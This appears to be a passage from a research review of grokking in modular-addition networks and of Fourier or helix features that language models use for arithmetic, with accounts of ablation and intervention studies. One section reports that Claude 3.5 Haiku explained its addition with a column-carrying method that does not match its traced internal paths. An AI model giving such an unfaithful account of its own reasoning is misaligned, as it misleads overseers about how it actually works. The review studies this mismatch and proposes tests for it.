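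Swaroop's conclusion that grokking sharpens an existing algorithm is fair for late training, but it goes too far for networks that have just memorised their training pairs. In the three such networks he examined more closely, no neuron met his threshold for being clearly periodic, and only 16% of neurons had the same strongest frequency for a, b and c. Chance would produce about 0.04%, so the structure was forming but far from complete.

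Extraction tests how well a network fits one assumed form of the algorithm, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the network has no algorithm. When Swaroop replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the trained networks scored 99.6% and those rebuilt from the extraction scored 0.8%. In the trained networks, the output phase often differed from the sum of the input phases by half a turn.

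### Changes behind a flat training loss

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan looked for changes inside a network while its performance on the training pairs stayed nearly constant. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on 80% of the table for p = 31 (768 training pairs and 193 held-out pairs). They chose the settings and the period to examine, from step 4,500 to step 12,000, before starting the 20 runs they report.

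During this period, every run kept 100% accuracy on the training pairs, and the training loss varied by 6.33% to 7.81%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

The networks got every training pair right, but their loss stayed near 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of only about 22% for the right answer.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tracked the hidden layer's Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in its activations that depends only on a + b. The fraction rose from about 0.02 to about 0.12. An ideal simple neuron with ReLU reaches only about 0.114, because most of its variation depends on a alone or b alone. The final value is therefore about what one would expect from a layer of well-formed periodic neurons.

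They also fitted new output weights to the hidden layer at intervals, using only the training pairs and leaving the network unchanged. These weights first reached 90% accuracy on the held-out pairs at step 6,500 in every run. The network's own output reached 90% between steps 9,631 and 11,665. So for more than 3,000 steps, the hidden layer could support correct answers on held-out pairs that the network was not yet giving reliably.

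This change was not visible in the training answers and was barely visible in the training loss, but it eventually showed in the held-out answers. The study is therefore good evidence that performance on training data is a poor guide to what is happening inside the network, but not that all behaviour is uninformative.

The training method was also unusual in that each step had a fixed length, however small the gradient, so the weights could keep moving while the loss was flat. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a more ordinary gradient step for the hidden layers of deeper networks, the networks still generalised, but their loss kept falling as they did.

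A more extreme case occurred in one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the table for p = 113. In all ten runs, training loss rose as the network generalised, by a median of 33%, although every training pair was correct at every check. The rise depended on an added factor that slowly shrank the logits during training, and when this factor was held constant, the loss fell.

In the transformers, new output weights fitted to the final layer reached 50% held-out accuracy a median of 1,200 steps after the network did. They reached it before the network only when Kumar and Sankaranarayanan restricted them to the eight strongest frequencies. How early a general rule can be detected therefore depends on the method used.

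### When the algorithm matters

Anyone can predict a correct network's answers at p = 59 by adding the two numbers and taking the remainder, whatever algorithm the network uses. One could therefore object that the algorithm makes no difference on a closed set of inputs. *Position* (2026) argues for behavioural tests that can detect differences in strategy, and predicts that many objections will take this form, in which the ends justify the means. It replies that systems can earn similar rewards while differing in strategy or robustness, and that scoring several outcomes at once does not remove the problem.

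The objection is right if only prediction matters. Some internal differences also have little practical effect. Mutlu froze the networks in each pair and trained new classifiers on their internal activations. Accuracy differed between the two training histories by 0.58 percentage points with 50 labelled images per digit, and by 0.09 with 500. But the algorithm can matter a great deal when a network is given new inputs, damaged or trained further.

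Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compare networks that compute the absolute value |x|. One they built by hand is correct for every x because it treats the two sides of zero as mirror images. Most networks trained from scratch match it within the range of their training data but don't extend the pattern beyond it, so tests within that range cannot distinguish the two kinds of network.

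A small disturbance to the logits can change the answer even if the inputs stay the same. For 46 + 20, this is much more likely with the Pizza than with the Clock.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a visual example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared two networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so one picture shows a network's answers to every input. Users of Picbreeder, a website for breeding images, evolved one network by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked. Gradient descent trained the other to produce the same picture, a skull.

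Changing one particular weight in the evolved network smoothly opened the skull's mouth, whereas changing the trained network's weights mostly distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that this kind of disorder also harms generalisation and learning in large models.

Lehman and Stanley tested the effect on further learning. They took networks that compute |x| and trained them on positive inputs only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original, many times over. In the hand-built network, one weight can change the slope on both sides, so training on positive inputs need not spoil the outputs for negative ones. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less than those trained from scratch, and so did the evolved image networks in a similar test. However, a large jump in slope could break the shared structure.

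Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied "ungrokking" in modular addition at p = 113. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised trains further on a smaller part of the addition table and stops generalising. Memorising fewer pairs takes smaller weights, so they expected weight decay to favour memorising again below some critical number of pairs.

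As predicted, the experiments found a sharp transition around the critical size, and the final test accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Nobody could have predicted these results from the network's correct answers alone. However, the prediction only requires distinguishing memorisation from a general method, not a Clock from a Pizza.

Lehman and Stanley's procedure could show whether that finer difference matters for further training too. One could train a Clock and a Pizza on half of the table to compute a + b + 1, then a + b again, and check the other half after each cycle. The new task only requires the output waves of each frequency to shift by one step, so both networks could in principle learn it without forgetting anything. If one forgot more than the other, the algorithm would affect further training even though both networks started with the same 3,481 correct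 answers.

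## Do the findings carry over to arithmetic in language models?

A network trained on modular addition learns only one table, whereas a language model learns arithmetic as part of learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Researchers have found periodic functions in language models too. These models use them for ordinary sums, where the answer doesn't wrap round to zero, and combine them with information about the answer's approximate size. Researchers disagree about whether the result is an algorithm or a large collection of rules of thumb.

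Most of the studies use numbers that are single tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In the models they examine, every number up to at least 361 has its own token. The token for 36 therefore contains no information about the digits 3 and 6, much like a one-hot input.

### Periodic functions in GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, an open language model with about 1.5 billion weights, on additions of numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly. They translated each layer's output into scores for the possible answers and found that the scores rose and fell in waves, the most prominent of which repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers. For 15 + 93, for example, one hidden layer raised the scores of all even numbers.

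These short waves do modular addition. An even answer that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8, by the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem with factors 2 and 5. Longer waves then provide the rough estimate of size needed to choose 108 over 98 and 118. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the waves have these separate roles by removing either the long ones, with periods above about 10, or the short ones. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

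| Waves removed | From attention | From hidden layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Short | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The errors fit the explanation. Without long waves in its hidden layers, the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly does the modular addition. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. Attention also carries information about a and b to the position where the answer appears, and it can pass on results that earlier hidden layers have computed. Removing attention's short waves could disrupt either process, even if attention did no arithmetic itself.

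The waves came from training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model of the same design only on additions, starting from random weights, no short waves stood out, accuracy reached only 94.44%, and many answers were off by one. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached 53.95% when trained the same way. When they gave it fixed number embeddings from a model trained on text, it reached 100% with all five random seeds.

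This differs from modular addition, where small networks learn waves from the table itself. The argument that waves suit a table of shifts doesn't apply to ordinary addition, because each row of its table contains a different set of answers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models learn ordinary addition from scratch, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines whether waves appear. With one token per number, several strategies work, and the representation a model learns depends on the optimiser.

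### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three language models without training them further. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They propose that these models represent a number x with nine quantities: x itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix, because a point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix.

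To test the idea in GPT-J, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced its internal state for that number with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. At the best layer, inserting the model's actual state for the right number raised the logit by 8.34, compared with 7.21 (86%) for the helix, 6.83 for the circles without the line, and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the periodic structure for addition. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, where it recovered 66% of the effect.

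The periods also suggest which errors to expect. The table gives an idealised score for 36 + 59 = 95, which treats all four waves as the same size and leaves out the linear part.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 and 96 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.116 |
| 85 and 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 3.809 |
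| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The waves separate 95 from its neighbours easily, but from 85 and 105 only narrowly. They cannot separate it from 195, so the model needs the linear part to do so. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10: 93% of them in GPT-J, 87% in Google's PaLM-2, and all of them in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But someone who adds 36 and 59 in columns and forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85. The errors are therefore weak evidence that the three closed models, whose internals Zhou and colleagues could not examine, use waves.

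Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add with the Clock, and they traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. Hidden layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and hidden layers 19 to 27 convert that into scores for the answer. With all but about 1% of the neurons held at their average values, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. Replacing the inputs to the remaining neurons with fitted waves and linear terms preserved roughly 75% of the performance obtained with the real inputs.

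There is good evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix, but this doesn't show how the model computes that helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the angle-sum identities but could not isolate that step. A Pizza would also end up with waves in a + b. In GPT-J, the neurons in layers 14 to 18 respond mainly to waves in a and waves in b, so the hidden layers there probably do most of the combining, as in many of the small networks. Llama's hidden layers are gated, meaning they multiply two functions of their input, so they could form the products in the identities more directly. The helix for a + b accounted for less of Llama's behaviour than of GPT-J's, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the gating is the reason.

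### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and about Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They tested all four basic operations on numbers up to 300. On addition, both Llama models scored 97%, Pythia 30% and GPT-J 23%. The Pythia and GPT-J scores aren't comparable with those of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who used smaller numbers and added instructions to their prompts.

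In Llama3-8B, the 200 most important neurons in each of the middle and late layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues compared each neuron's activity with simple rules about a range ("the result is between 150 and 180"), a remainder ("the first number is even") or a pattern of digits. A neuron matched a rule if at least 60% of the problems the rule covered were among those where the neuron had the most effect. Of the important neurons, 91% matched at least one rule. For 226 − 68, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the score of 158, and many small contributions like this together give 158 the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and consider it neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

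They ran two kinds of ablation:

- **By rule.** Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems covered by that rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Other problems suffered less.
- **By problem.** Removing neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

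Nikankin and colleagues also looked at problems that Llama3-8B got wrong. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on these than on the problems it got right. A lack of rules did not cause the errors, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average.

### Can both accounts be right?

The ablations show that answers depend on many specialised neurons, but a network running a Clock or a Pizza would probably give the same results. In such a network, a simple neuron's response to an approximate coset would look like a rule about remainders, and removing the neurons active for a sum should damage that sum most. The imperfect accuracy doesn't rule out a wave-based method either, since noise can cause errors when the margin is small.

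A better test is whether the rules follow from a few waves. The individual neurons that Nikankin and colleagues list give mixed evidence on this. In the last layer of Llama3-8B, one neuron's ten highest-scoring numbers all end in 63 or 64, including 164, 363 and 963, as a wave with period 100 would produce. Another neuron in that layer has exactly the numbers from 250 to 259 as its top ten, but a wave with period 100 should give numbers such as 155 and 355 equally high scores.

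In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the hidden layer in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, that help to compute sums. The neurons form separate groups, and each group computes the sum for a wave of a different period. So a small set of neurons with recognisable patterns, as Nikankin and colleagues describe, can build the periodic representation that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

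The two accounts may therefore describe different stages. Middle layers could compute the sum using waves, and later layers could turn it into a specific answer using neurons that act like rules about ranges and digits. This is a hypothesis, because the studies used different versions of Llama and chose their neurons in different ways. One could test it as McCracken and colleagues tested small networks, by substituting fitted waves for the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified and checking how many answers remain correct.

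### Adding months and weekdays

Feucht and colleagues also studied modular questions, such as which month comes six months after August. Llama-3.1-8B appears to compute 6 + 8 = 14 first and then convert 14 into February, even though its circular representation of the months might suggest a Clock with a modulus of 12. This is close to the intended algorithm, which the small networks do not use.

The evidence comes from interchange interventions. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". Questions about weekdays and hours gave similar results, with a success rate of at least 40% in all three tasks.

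In the other direction, copying from a question about months into an ordinary sum produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases. These cases include answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, an error that waves with periods dividing 100 would allow. Sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although both stand for March and a Clock with a modulus of 12 would not need to distinguish them.

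The model seems to be weakest at the last step, converting the sum to a month. It had trouble with questions such as "twenty months after October", but when it got a question about months wrong, the copied state still contained the right sum in 63% of interventions. It isn't clear whether the model subtracts 12 or has learned which month goes with each sum.

The model still uses waves, but their periods are 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Feucht and colleagues used ordinary addition to find directions for these waves in the model's state, then changed the state along them. This moved the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours towards the chosen sums, though they had to make the waves ten times their normal size. The results show that a circular embedding is poor evidence for how a model computes with it, since the months lie on a circle of 12 but the model adds in base 10.

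### Claude's explanation of its own method

In 2025, Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found paths that work in parallel. One path estimates the sum, and another determines that it ends in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to it, so the model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1 to the tens.

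However, when asked how it found the answer, Claude described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. This method is correct, but it doesn't match the paths that Anthropic found.

The mismatch arises because a language model can learn to describe carrying the 1 from the many descriptions in its training text, whatever its own layers do. Predicting text does not require a model's explanations to match its internal steps. If a model would give the same explanation whether it used a lookup table, a Clock or column addition, then that explanation, like a correct answer at p = 59, is not evidence for any of them.

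The comparison depends on Anthropic's approximate account of the internal paths. In the general method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, researchers replace the hidden layers with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then trace the steps in this replacement model. Even so, the split between size and last digit agrees well with what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL by a different method.

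This case doesn't show that a model's explanations of itself are always wrong. To test whether an explanation depends on the method the model uses, researchers could disable the path that computes the last digit and ask the model to explain its answer again. If the answer changed but the model still described the same carrying step, the explanation would not depend on that path.

When a model writes out the columns of a calculation before it answers, those digits become part of its input and can affect the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. Researchers can test for this effect by changing a digit and seeing whether the answer changes.

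### What limits the comparison

When p = 59, researchers can check every input to a modular arithmetic network. Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran all 10,000 sums in their range, but they used only one prompt per model, and the wording affected accuracy considerably. Nobody can list every way of asking a language model to add, so researchers can't exhaustively test a claim that the model is functionally equivalent to addition.

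Interventions also explain less of a language model's behaviour. Many small networks kept perfect accuracy when their first-layer neurons were replaced with waves, but the waves fitted to GPT-J's neurons gave only about three quarters of the real neurons' performance. The missing performance may come from other methods, errors in the fit, or neurons that also serve other functions. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to it, so many of the important neurons contribute to more than one operation.

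The small networks therefore provide useful hypotheses about language models, but not conclusions. Language models also use periodic functions, but the competition between the Clock and Pizza algorithms may not occur in them, because they have many layers in which to combine waves and can also use the size of the numbers. The language models studied all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may work differently.

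### Testing longer numbers

Longer numbers allow a test of extrapolation that isn't possible with the closed table at p = 59. A language model represents a ten-digit number as several tokens, all of which appeared in its training data, so researchers can test it on sums that almost certainly did not. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to memorise, so good accuracy on random pairs would rule out a memorised table of whole sums.

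It would also rule out a method that relied only on rough size and the last digit. For 36 + 59, the estimate has to be within 5 of 95, but for ten-digit numbers it would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion. The model would need separate information about the middle digits. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token.

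The same paper describes a model of errors by Wen and colleagues, who propose that in sums of around ten digits, noise can push an internal carry signal past the boundary between two digits, which makes a digit wrong by one. This suggests a way to tell a noisy carry signal from column addition. In 4,512 + 3,487 = 7,999, every column after the first adds up to 9, so column addition needs no carrying and the sum should be easy. But 512 and 487 add up to 999, just below the 1,000 needed to carry a 1 into the first column, so a model with a noisy carry signal should be unusually likely to answer 8,999.

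A strict extrapolation test also requires knowing how long the sums in the training data were. If the model was trained on many other ten-digit sums, success would show that it generalises to new pairs of numbers, but not whether it generalises to new lengths. Researchers could test that by training a model on sums of up to six digits and then giving it ten-digit sums. Even then, success would rule out only methods that work just for short numbers.
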